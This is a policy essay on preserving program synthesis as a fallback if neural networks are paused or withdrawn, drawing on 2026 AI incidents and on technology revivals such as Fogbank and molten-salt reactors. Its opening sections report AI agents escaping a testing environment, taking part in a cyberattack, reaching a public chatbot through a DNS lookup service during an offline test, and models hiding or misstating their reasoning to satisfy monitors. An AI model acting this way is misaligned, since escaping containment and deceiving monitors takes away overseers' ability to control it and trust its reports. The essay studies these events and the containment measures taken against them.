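The first restriction of 2026 came from the United States government, which ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Siddiqui (2026), in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*, the order concerned a way to bypass the models' safeguards and use them to look for weaknesses in software. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. The Commerce Department reviewed the security concerns and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

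In July, thousands of OpenAI's agents escaped from their closed testing environment. Hundreds of them took part in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold in mid-August.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) listed closer monitoring, more training in intended behaviour, and tighter security as OpenAI's remedies for misbehaving neural networks. Monitoring alone used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it covered. OpenAI also expected AI models, themselves neural networks, to do most of its security work soon, "including defending against other models".

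The new controls failed on 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) describes an agent taking an information-search test without internet access. The agent could still reach a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, and it used that service to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

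When work resumed, the containment was stricter. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, its most advanced training now has no live internet access, its strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also argued that developers should have to document the safety of any such reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

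By November, some insiders wanted to go further and have companies stop training new models, while others thought researchers could solve the control problem. People also debated whether to keep future models for internal use. Mills (2026) reported these views in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drawing on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates.

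On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would not start training its next model until at least January. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay.

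Restrictions on neural networks followed the incidents, but they were short. The US order lasted 18 days, and OpenAI's general pauses lasted two weeks or less. In the earlier example of a three-year withdrawal, organisations needed two years to deploy the fallback even with a reserve. None of the completed stops in 2026 lasted nearly that long.

### Remedies that keep neural networks

The companies mainly proposed ways to build neural networks more safely or more slowly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlined a law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the most advanced systems. The principles did not include a change of architecture. Amodei said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but stopping is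 different from switching to another method.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how capable AI should become relative to people. In *People must remain in control of the future*, they also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI".

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested a way to measure such limits. As Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, he wants the industry to use perplexity, which measures how well a language model predicts text. A model gives a probability p to each word, or piece of a word, that actually comes next. Over N of them:

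perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

If a model gives every correct word a probability of 25%, its perplexity is 4, the same as if it were guessing among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would presumably set a minimum perplexity. Developers could keep using neural networks that stay above the minimum, so they would have little reason to change method.

Governments had not agreed on a response either. White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* reported mixed reactions among policymakers in September. The US order in June specified which models Anthropic had to withdraw but left customers to find their own replacements. It didn't cover OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which Anthropic argued had the same flaw, so the obvious replacement for a withdrawn neural network was another neural network. Some governments fund neurosymbolic systems and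 formal methods through programs such as DARPA's ANSR and ARIA's Safeguarded AI, but both programs began before these incidents.

This is only weak evidence about what would follow a much worse accident. The 2026 incidents exposed private images and affected government websites, but they caused far less harm than might turn most voters against neural networks. The proposals also became stricter, moving from better containment in August to limits on capability in November.

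Better containment might also become less convincing as a response if the danger seemed to come from the method itself. Mills's sources said that the most advanced internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given false accounts of it to satisfy monitors. If repeated efforts failed to fix this, the case for considering a different architecture would be stronger than it was in 2026.

### Who would have to back the switch

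Large AI developers have the most money and engineers, but their models, chips and staff are suited to neural networks. A developer that switched alone would fall behind competitors that didn't. It would have a reason to switch if a law stopped both it and its competitors from using neural networks, or if there were already evidence that another method could do valuable work.

A start-up could provide that demonstration without beating the large developers at everything. It could show that its method worked, was safer and would cause only a modest delay, then persuade a large developer to adopt the method or buy the company. Chollet and Knoop's company, Ndea, might try something similar, though its method relies partly on neural networks and would be of limited use if they were withdrawn. Any start-up would have to demonstrate its method before the crisis, because investors and officials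 would have little time to judge an untested idea afterwards.

Governments have the authority to force a change. Anthropic disabled its models within about a day of the June order. But ordering a company to stop takes much less money and expertise than building a replacement. DARPA's ANSR programme cost $19 million in its most expensive year, whereas a near-competitive system might cost $500 million a year, on the assumption used earlier. A government that wanted such a system would need a new budget, an agency to run the project and buyers for the result.

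Hospitals, banks and power companies would need an alternative most urgently, but most of them couldn't finance a new kind of AI. They would probably go back to older software and hire more staff. A usable product would help them more than a research group would, since few of them could turn a prototype into a reliable system.

Plans for a reserve could cover this step as well as the technical ones. For example, a funder could arrange in advance for a public agency to test the fallback and for a few hospitals to try it in one department. Such arrangements wouldn't guarantee a backer, but they would give officials something specific to fund.

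### Shared failure

A backup is of little use if the same event disables both it and the main system, which engineers call a common-cause failure. For example, an emergency generator that runs on mains gas will keep a building lit when the electricity fails, but not when an earthquake cuts off both gas and electricity.

Neural-guided search and using a model to write programs both depend on neural networks, so if the authorities withdrew all neural networks, only pure search could keep producing new programs as before.

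| Version | Scaling stall | Transparency rule | Withdrawal of neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure search | Available | Available | Available |
| Neural-guided search | Available | Available if the rule covers only the finished program | Only without its network, unless small networks stay legal |
| Model-written programs | Available | Available if the rule covers only the finished program | No new programs, though finished ones can run |

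A method is "available" if people could use it, even if it is too weak for the task. The pure-search system AlexNot, for example, was too weak to solve most ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

A fallback can look safer than it is if several versions of it could fail together. Suppose each of the three versions has a 20% chance of being good enough, and these chances are independent. The probability that at least one works is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. If a crisis rules out the two versions that use neural networks, the probability falls to 20%. The remaining version, pure search, is the weakest of the three at most tasks today, so the true figure would probably be lower.

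Withdrawing neural networks could also disable some finished programs, such as RHO's robot controller, because they call neural networks as they run. A program that only manipulates text or numbers would continue to work. People could maintain it by hand, though they might struggle if it had thousands of unfamiliar functions.

Even a pure-search group may depend on neural networks in its daily work. Claude helped to develop AlexNot, for example. If programmers are used to language models writing their code and finding their bugs, they will be slower without them in a crisis, when speed matters most. A funder could ask the group to work without neural tools for a few weeks each year. The group would find out which skills and documents it lacked, though it would lose some progress.

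### How a fallback could undo a pause

Some people want governments to pause development of more capable AI so that researchers have time to make it safe. From their point of view, a good fallback might be dangerous, because it would let developers continue with another method.

Limits on computing power are one way to enforce a pause, because training a large neural network takes many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which inspectors can look for. Program search can use far less computing power. DreamCoder's attempt to work out list programming from a few primitives took about a year of processor time, or about 3 × 10^17 calculations at 10 billion a second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model belongs in its most capable class if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. A threshold low enough to cover DreamCoder would have to be about 30 million times lower,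 and would also cover a lot of ordinary computing.

A limit based on perplexity would have a similar gap. Pure search for robot controllers or spreadsheet formulas doesn't assign probabilities to text, so it has no perplexity to measure.

A pause could also speed up program-based research. If the law prohibited training large neural networks, some of the researchers who had trained them would move to whatever remained legal, and investors might follow. A reserve would make that move easier by giving the researchers working software and experienced colleagues.

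The head start would then be a disadvantage. Suppose a government pauses neural networks for ten years, and program-based AI would take twelve years to become equally dangerous if researchers had to start again. The pause would provide ten years of safety. If the reserve gave researchers a four-year head start, program-based AI would become equally dangerous after eight years, and the pause would provide two fewer years of safety.

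This objection assumes that program-based AI could become very powerful. An opponent who thinks hand-designed methods will never catch up with neural networks has no reason to fear them during a pause. The danger would also depend on what the programs could do, since a narrow programming language can rule out many harmful actions. The objection is strongest against a general system that learns its own concepts and can run any code. Such a system could also replace the most neural networks.

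### Research limits in draft agreements

A treaty might also restrict research, because methods that need little computing power could get around limits on training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of extinction from advanced AI, has published a detailed example, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the proposed agreement, a coalition of countries would halt dangerous advances until AI development can proceed without catastrophic risks.

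Scher and colleagues' draft would still allow some medium-scale training, but inspectors would check that it used only approved methods, perhaps from a published list. They would treat any new method or algorithm they found as evidence of restricted research. Governments would also gather intelligence, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the restricted research.

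The draft makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars. FlashFill or a program that forecasts a shop's sales would probably qualify. A project that uses library learning to build a general replacement for language models might not, because it would develop new AI methods with broad uses. These are inferences from the draft's general approach, and real negotiators could choose different limits.

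If the treaty restricted new research but allowed the use of known methods, it would affect the levels of readiness differently. An archive and a set of maintained tools could survive, but an active group exists to produce new results, and those might be illegal. The fallback would stay at whatever quality it had reached when the treaty took effect. That is a reason to do the difficult research beforehand, though supporters of a pause might see it as a reason to ban the research sooner.

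Inspections of medium-scale training might also miss program search, because its runs are so small. Enforcement would then depend mainly on knowing who the researchers are. A public reserve could help, since its staff would be known and its grants could require publication. A ban that closed the reserve might scatter its staff among private groups that are harder to monitor.

Negotiators could instead license a few laboratories to study alternatives under inspection. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) leaves some room for this, since it warns of catastrophe if anyone builds superhuman AI "using present methods" and doesn't rule out that people might one day find safer ones. But a licence would need a test of whether a method was safer, and no such test exists for program-based AI in general.

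These texts are starting points for discussion. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which covers similar material, comes from people who say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. A funder can't plan around the texts' exact wording, but should expect that a treaty strict enough to stop neural networks for years might also regulate whatever might replace them.

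### Whether a permitted alternative would make a pause easier to accept

A fallback could also help bring about a pause by reducing what people would have to give up. Suppose a government expects a pause to prevent $900 billion of harm a year but to cost $1 trillion a year in lost benefits, so it refuses. If a permitted alternative could supply 15% of those benefits, the cost would fall to $850 billion and the government would accept. An alternative much worse than neural networks could therefore change the decision if the decision was close. If the government expected a pause to prevent only $500 billion of harm, the alternative would have to supply at least half the lost benefits.

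Some jobs and investments would also survive a pause, because researchers could move to permitted work and companies would have something new to sell. That might weaken resistance from people who would otherwise lose their jobs or investments.

Amodei opposes a pause because he wants to stop authoritarian states from building powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and thinks people can build it safely. A good alternative to neural networks would supply some of those benefits, but it wouldn't reassure him about rival states unless inspectors could confirm that those states had stopped too. A powerful method that needed little computing power would make the inspectors' task harder.

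Program-based AI would also have to compete with existing neural networks. A pause on more capable models could leave current ones in use, and MIRI's draft would allow self-driving cars, which depend on neural networks. These systems would supply far more of the benefits lost to a pause than pure search could. Program-based AI would matter much in negotiations only if governments were considering a ban that also covered existing networks.

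The alternative would have to be useful enough to make a ban bearable, but too limited to defeat the ban's purpose. Narrow systems come closest to this. A hospital could use a synthesized program to forecast how much of each drug it will need, and inspectors could confirm that the program's language only has commands for handling dates and quantities. Negotiators would find this alternative more convincing if several hospitals had already been using the program for a year.

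## How quickly a neglected paradigm can be revived

A hospital could have a year's experience with a synthesized program before a crisis only if someone had kept the research going. A funder who let the research lapse would save money every year but accept a delay once the fallback was needed. Nobody has had to revive program synthesis from nothing, so any estimate of that delay has to draw on other technologies that people lost or abandoned and later revived, and on what AI systems can now rebuild.

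*Revival time* here starts with the decision to revive a method, not with its abandonment. The United States gave up molten-salt reactors in 1976 and China began a large programme in 2011, with little national-level work anywhere in between. Those 35 years show how long a method can go without a sponsor, not how long the work takes once someone funds it.

### Three parts of the work

People who revive a method have to recover what earlier researchers knew, including their tacit knowledge. They have to train staff and build tools, which may include software, laboratories or factories. They also have to catch up with a rival method that kept improving in the meantime. These steps overlap, so adding up the time each one takes gives a cautiously high estimate of the total.

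The time needed to catch up depends on how fast both methods improve. If the rival is G doublings ahead, the revived method improves by f doublings a year and the rival by g, then:

catch-up time = G / (f − g)

For example, a rival that is eight times as good as the revived method is three doublings ahead. If the revived method doubles its performance every year, it catches up in three years when the rival has stopped improving, and in six when the rival doubles every two years. If the rival doubles every year or faster, the revived method never catches up.

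METR's time horizons for neural networks currently double more than three times a year, so a small revived field could hardly catch up before the fallback was needed. A scaling stall would almost stop neural networks' progress but leave the existing gap. If governments withdrew neural networks, program-based AI would only have to beat older software and human staff.

A reserve saves only part of the revival time. An active research group keeps the knowledge, people and tools, but unless it has matched neural networks all along, it still has to catch up once the fallback is needed. If revival takes eight years after research has lapsed and five with a reserve, the reserve saves three years.

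### Fogbank

Fogbank is a classified material in the W76, a warhead for US submarine missiles. The United States made it in the 1980s and later dismantled the plant, though a small pilot plant survived. In 2000, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's warheads, began a programme to extend the W76's life and needed to make Fogbank again. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), an audit for Congress, found that the agency had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who understood it had retired or left.

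NNSA knew this was one of the programme's highest risks. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process, to practise in the pilot plant during construction, and to develop an easier substitute. Then it temporarily moved the pilot plant's money to other projects, and it dropped the substitute because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. A review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against the attitude that "we did it before so we can do it again". The new plant, the site's first new manufacturing facility in 30 years, opened about a year late after disputes over safety rules.

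In March 2007, NNSA discovered problems with its final batches of Fogbank. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* relays the explanation later published in a Los Alamos journal. Engineers had reconstructed the process from historical records, and their Fogbank was purer than the original. The warhead needed an impurity in the original, so they had to change the process to restore it.

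If the original workers didn't know that the impurity mattered, they couldn't have documented it, and rehiring them might not have helped. A plant that had never stopped would have kept making the right material without anyone understanding why. This is a reason to keep a working system as well as documents and experts.

The delay pushed the first refurbished warhead from September 2007 to September 2008 and added $69 million in costs. GAO divides this into $22 million to fix the Fogbank production problems, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep a second plant ready to assemble warheads during that year, which included maintaining its technicians' skills.

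The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which disputes claims that the weapons laboratories are losing their expertise, reads the audit as evidence of bad management. The dates partly support this view. The plant opened in about March 2006, and the Center says NNSA has produced Fogbank successfully since spring 2008. Relearning the process therefore took about two years once the plant was running, as NNSA had predicted. Most of the eight years from the decision to the first warhead went on planning, construction and neglected preparation.

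### Tacit knowledge and copies of the atomic bomb

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, made the best-known argument that written records aren't enough to revive a technology. They concluded from the history of the bomb and interviews with its designers that if design stopped and nobody learned from the last generation of designers, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them again would have to repeat part of the original invention.

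Their strongest evidence concerns countries that tried to copy an existing bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article they wrote the same year, describes how the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers set out to copy it. They had excellent physicists and Stalin's full support, yet they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain's copy also took longer than the Manhattan Project, even though Britain had scientists who had worked on the original, and the result was a significantly different design.

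The Soviet Union needed some of that time to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, which had nothing to do with tacit knowledge. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, and accept that people willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. The same could be true of program-based AI. A hospital that needs an adequate forecasting program next month has an easier problem than a laboratory that wants to match the best systems of the past.

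They also looked at knowledge that people had put into software, which is closer to program synthesis. By the 1990s, American designers worked with simulation programs of up to a million lines. The designers insisted that these programs didn't replace human judgement, and that no more than a few dozen people in the country had full experience. They had an interest in saying so, since it made them harder to replace, but any neglected field could plausibly end up with a million lines of code that only a few dozen people can use well.

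A neglected field can lose more than its expertise. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, skills, meanings and institutions, all of which can break down. The equivalents for program synthesis might be its software, its specialists, the belief that it is worth doing, and the courses and conferences that attract students. An archive preserves the software and the papers, but not the other three.

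### Molten-salt reactors

Most nuclear reactors use solid fuel. In the molten-salt reactors that Oak Ridge National Laboratory developed, the fuel was dissolved in hot liquid salt that flowed through the reactor. MacPherson (1985), a former director of the programme, tells its story in *The Molten Salt Reactor Adventure*.

The molten-salt reactor came from an attempt to build a nuclear-powered bomber, on which the Air Force spent more than $1 billion between 1946 and 1961, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022). When interest in the bomber faded, Oak Ridge turned to civilian power in 1956 with an initial $2 million a year. MacPherson says the staff and research already in place gave the new programme "a tremendous head start". Oak Ridge began designing an experimental reactor in the summer of 1960 and started it up in June 1965. The reactor ran for more than 13,000 hours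 at full power, according to the laboratory.

The government still ended the programme. *Molten Salt* (Krause, 1973), a local newspaper article, reported that the work cost $5 million a year and directly involved about 100 people when the government announced the decision in January 1973. The programme restarted a year later and closed for good in 1976. MacPherson gives two main reasons. Only people in Oak Ridge really understood the technology, so it had little political support elsewhere. The team had also prudently waited for its experiment to succeed before asking for more money, and by then a rival design, the liquid-metal fast breeder, was absorbing the budget. Putting all of a reserve's specialists in one institute helps with critical mass, but it could also leave the reserve with little political support elsewhere.

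The programme's records survived after it ended. MacPherson called the technology "exceedingly well documented", with 36 periodic reports among other records, and he had great hopes for a new project in Italy. Researchers in Japan, France, India and the Soviet Union were also interested. Good records made a revival possible but did not bring one about, as none of these researchers had built such a reactor by the time China took up the idea.

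China launched its molten-salt reactor programme in January 2011 with a budget of 3 billion yuan, or $444 million, according to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten-salt reactor cleared for start up*. *Future Advanced Nuclear Fission Energy* (Shanghai Institute of Applied Physics, 2017) describes a team of about 750 people and a research agreement with Oak Ridge. China also had some earlier experience, since a group in Shanghai had run a small test reactor at almost zero power in 1971.

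Even so, the team had to develop a corrosion-resistant nickel alloy, a dense graphite, very pure salts, a way to separate lithium isotopes, and suitable pumps and valves. The institute says the industries for such things were "virtually blank in China". According to World Nuclear News' *Chinese molten salt reactor achieves conversion of thorium-uranium fuel*, construction began in September 2018 and reportedly finished in August 2021, the operating licence came in June 2023, and the reactor started up on 11 October 2023.

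The Chinese reactor started up almost 13 years after the programme's launch. The experienced Oak Ridge team had gone from design to start-up in five years, or nine counting from the start of the civilian programme in 1956. The Chinese reactor is also smaller, at 2 megawatts of heat compared with 8. Lost skills do not explain the whole difference, because China pursued two reactor designs at once, had more ambitious aims for its fuel, and spent over two years between the reported end of construction and start-up. But the team with experience, suppliers and equipment was still much faster than the one that had only the reports and some help from the original laboratory.

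The revival isn't finished. 蕃新聞's *大陸發展下一代核電 全球首座釷基熔鹽實驗堆 2035年前拚百MW示範發電* (2026) reports that engineers still have to show that the equipment can withstand decades of heat, radiation and corrosion. China plans to build a 10-megawatt research reactor next and a 100-megawatt demonstration reactor by about 2035, which would be 24 years after the launch. In 1972, Oak Ridge proposed to build and run a demonstration reactor within 11 years, for $350 million.

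Letting the American programme lapse was cheaper than keeping it going, because nobody urgently needed the reactors in the meantime. Consumer prices in the United States rose about fivefold between 1973 and 2011, so $5 million a year in 1973 was equivalent to about $25 million in 2011. Thirty-five years at that level would have cost nearly $900 million in 2011 dollars, about twice the Chinese budget, and would have paid only for a research team. If an emergency in 2011 had required the reactors, the extra years of waiting for them could have cost far more than $900 million.

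### Neural networks

Neural networks took decades to revive because researchers lacked large enough data sets and, according to the interview with Joshua Tenenbaum that Klinger and colleagues quote, fast enough computers and better engineering. Nobody had to rediscover backpropagation, because researchers could learn it from published papers.

Continued research on neural networks meant that someone was ready when powerful enough computers arrived, even though the research hadn't produced those computers. The image-recognition network that won over much of the field in 2012 came from the group of Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks since the 1970s. Newcomers could probably have caught up by reading the literature, but we can't know how long that would have taken.

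Program synthesis may also need an advance that hasn't happened yet, such as a new kind of chip or a much better way to narrow the search. In *Why Program Synthesis Approaches Have Struggled*, Park (2025) points out that program search runs mainly on ordinary processors and gains little from the graphics chips that made neural networks practical. If such an advance is needed, a crash programme after a trigger could spend a lot of money and still have to wait for it. A reserve group would need the same advance, but it might discover this years earlier.

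### What set the pace

| Case | What was missing | What people had | Time, and cost where known | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fogbank | The plant, most of the staff, many records | A pilot plant and some records | 8 years, about 2 of them relearning; $69 million over budget | Building the plant, then an unrecorded impurity |
| Soviet copy of the bomb | Plutonium and practical skills | A detailed description of the design | 4 years | Plutonium production and engineering |
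| Molten-salt reactors in China | Experienced staff and specialised suppliers | Full American reports and help from Oak Ridge | Almost 13 years to a small experiment; $444 million budget | Materials, equipment and approvals |
| Neural networks | Fast computers and large data sets | Published methods and a few committed groups | Decades | Progress in computing |

In every row of the table, much of the time was spent on physical things such as plants, plutonium, alloys or chips. Program synthesis needs few of these, since DreamCoder ran on ordinary processors, and that is a good reason to expect a faster revival. The best guide to how long the other work would take is probably the two years of relearning at the Fogbank plant after the building was ready.

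This list is biased because it leaves out methods that were never revived. In 1959, a government task force compared molten-salt reactors with two other liquid-fuel designs, one based on water and the other on bismuth. The government dropped the other two after the review, so they have no revival time to put in the table, and neither does the nuclear bomber. A fair sample would include many methods whose revival time is "never", either because they didn't work or because nobody with money wanted them again.

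These cases also differ from an emergency in which a fallback would be needed, because the Navy could keep using its old warheads while it waited for new ones, and China had other sources of electricity. An emergency might speed up a revival, as one sped up development of the original bomb, or it might cause expensive mistakes. None of these cases shows which is more likely for program synthesis.

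### Code as a record

Software leaves a fuller record than a factory does. The code for a system like DreamCoder contains every setting its developers used, including any whose importance they didn't notice. If an odd constant mattered as the Fogbank impurity did, it would still be in the code. Engineers could run the old code, compare its results with the published ones, and change one part at a time to see what mattered, which NNSA could not do with a dismantled plant.

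Old programs stop running when the libraries and operating systems they depend on change, so somebody has to maintain them or preserve the whole environment. Code also usually doesn't record what the developers tried and rejected, or why, so a new team could spend months on ideas that the old one had already found useless.

Park's post suggests that a good deal of knowledge about program synthesis is tacit. A small change to the building blocks of a domain-specific language can drastically alter the search in ways hard to predict or debug. People presumably learn to design such languages by building several that don't work. Because each attempt takes a lot of engineering, researchers can't easily try 20 variations, as someone with standard neural-network software can.

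The same post says that five years after DreamCoder's release, others had produced few replications or variants of it, although the field was still active. Its developers hadn't packaged its parts for reuse, so anyone who wanted a different version had to rebuild most of it. The fastest search programs are also written in languages that many AI researchers don't use, such as C and OCaml. Park wants an equivalent of PyTorch, the software that made neural networks easy to assemble from standard parts.

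Park is one practitioner, and some people did build on DreamCoder. Stitch, for example, is a faster successor to its compression phase. But if Park's account is broadly right, a funder can see the problem before any lapse, because new researchers already spend much of the time on tools that researchers would spend during a revival. A shared set of tools would help them now and shorten any later revival, even if funding stopped as soon as the tools were finished.

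### What AI systems can already rebuild

AI could make this history a poor guide to future revivals. If a language model can reconstruct an abandoned field in a few weeks, keeping the field alive saves only those weeks.

In *Import AI 478*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders, Clark (2026) describes ProgramBench, a direct test of rebuilding software. An AI system receives a finished program and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a program that does the same thing. The 200 tasks include databases, language interpreters and video tools. When the benchmark came out in May 2026, no model could pass all the tests for any task. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 passed all the tests on 37 tasks (18.5%) and more than 95% of the tests on 70.5% of tasks.

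The difference between those two figures matters for a revival because a copy that passes 96% of its tests could still fail in the part that someone most needs. It would look finished, much as the purer Fogbank looked like an improvement. But people reviving program synthesis would normally have the source code, so their task would be easier than ProgramBench. Clark expects models to come close to the benchmark's ceiling by the end of 2027.

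Hobbyists now use AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a task that used to take teams of volunteers years. The work suits AI agents because software can compare the rebuilt version with the original.

Mathematics provides a second example. Resolution, an AI safety company, wanted a version of Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities that a computer could check. The theorem shows how to replace the sharp points and crossings of certain geometric shapes with smooth ones. According to Clark, a researcher and several AI agents first wrote a 112-page plan, divided into very small steps that closely followed the existing literature. Another agent then carried out the plan, starting further agents to work out the mathematics, write the formal proof and check that the work stayed on track.

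The project took about a week, cost an estimated $135,000 and produced about 600,000 lines of proof. Resolution had done similar work before and gave the agents skills from those projects. A team new to the subject might need longer to write a good plan, even if the agents carried it out just as quickly.

Clark's third example is closest to building an AI system from scratch. One researcher at the start-up Mirendil trained a language model for coding in three and a half months, with less than $10 million of computing. Clark thinks that a year earlier this would have taken a team of ten or more. So AI can reduce the number of specialists a revival needs, as well as the time it takes. But that researcher worked in the most popular part of the field, with mature tools and thousands of papers to draw on. Somebody reviving program synthesis would have fewer of both.

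### Where the known target runs out

Rebuilding the programs and formalizing the theorem were tasks with known targets, and a computer could check whether the AI had reached them. An archive of program synthesis research would supply similar targets. For example, an AI system could be told to reproduce DreamCoder, and software could check whether the new version also solved 79.6% of the text-editing problems and learned to sort lists. Reproducing old systems, which is one part of a revival, could soon take only weeks.

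Researchers would revive the paradigm, though, to finish what DreamCoder's developers had only begun. The developers named noisy data, common sense and natural language as unsolved problems. No archive contains a system that solves them with program search, so researchers would have no existing system to copy or proof to follow.

AI can help even when there is no known answer to copy. RHO's coding agents had no finished robot controller to imitate, but they improved their programs over 200 generations because a simulator could score each one. AI could similarly speed up the search for better domain-specific languages or compression rules wherever researchers have a score they trust.

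Choosing which score to improve is harder. The engineers at the Fogbank plant could measure purity, but purity was the wrong goal. A revived field could make the same mistake by improving its scores on grid puzzles without building anything a hospital could use. Current models don't seem to help much with this choice, since METR's staff asked models to design new evaluations and found none of them useful.

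Some work also can't go faster than events outside the computer. Researchers can test a forecasting program on old records in minutes, but a trial of how hospital staff use the program over a winter will take the whole winter.

These limits put a ceiling on how much time AI can save. If AI makes a share q of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the project takes this fraction of its original time:

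(1 − q) + q/k

If AI does 70% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 37% as long as before. Even if that 70% took no time, the project would still take 30% as long, so the share of the work that AI can't speed up matters most.

### An estimate for program synthesis

The table applies this formula to a revival after a ten-year lapse. It assumes that someone maintained an archive, that a sponsor then pays for about 200 people, and that the method can be made to work. The tenfold speed-up comes from Clark's comparison of Mirendil's lone researcher with a team of ten. The other inputs are judgements.

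| Part of the revival | Without AI help | Share of work that AI speeds up tenfold | With AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovering what earlier researchers knew | 3–12 months | 90% | 2–10 weeks |
| Rebuilding people and tools | 1–3 years | 70% | 4–13 months |
| Making the method adequate for real tasks | 2–8 years | 50% | 1–4½ years |
| Total | 3–12 years | | 1½–6 years |

The estimate in the first row is at most half of the two years NNSA needed to relearn how to make Fogbank, because code is a better record than a few notes about a factory. The upper figure should be higher if nobody had kept the archive in working order. For the second row, we assume that engineers from neighbouring fields, such as formal verification, could become useful in about a year, while people without that background would need about as long as a doctorate takes to learn to design good languages. Both estimates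 would be lower after a shorter lapse, since a sponsor could rehire some of the original researchers.

The third row is the least certain. Its lower estimate is two years because forecasting and a few other jobs already have suitable building blocks. Its upper estimate, eight years, is somewhat less than the 11 that Oak Ridge's experienced team thought it needed to go from a successful experiment to a demonstration. Even eight years would probably be too short if the aim were to replace neural networks in general, and not only in a few well-chosen jobs.

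An active reserve would save roughly the time listed in the first two rows. Its head start would therefore be between 15 months and four years without AI help, and between 5 and 16 months with it. The longer range applies if a crisis puts language models out of use, and the shorter one if scaling stalls. The shorter range is well below the two and a half years that justified a $50 million budget in the earlier example. That range could be even shorter if scaling stalls later, because the models available then may be much better than today's at rebuilding software.

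We would learn more about the first two rows by running two or three of the rebuilding tests described earlier, with and without AI, than by making any number of comparisons with reactors and warheads.

The reserve might also shorten the time in the third row by making progress before the trigger. Ten people working for ten years do 100 person-years of research. A sponsor with 200 trained people could do the same amount in six months, but only if they could all work at once. That isn't possible when each experiment's design depends on the previous result, or when a trial has to fit a hospital's schedule. A small group would therefore add most to its head start by running the slow trials early and leaving the work that many people or AI agents could do quickly until it was needed.
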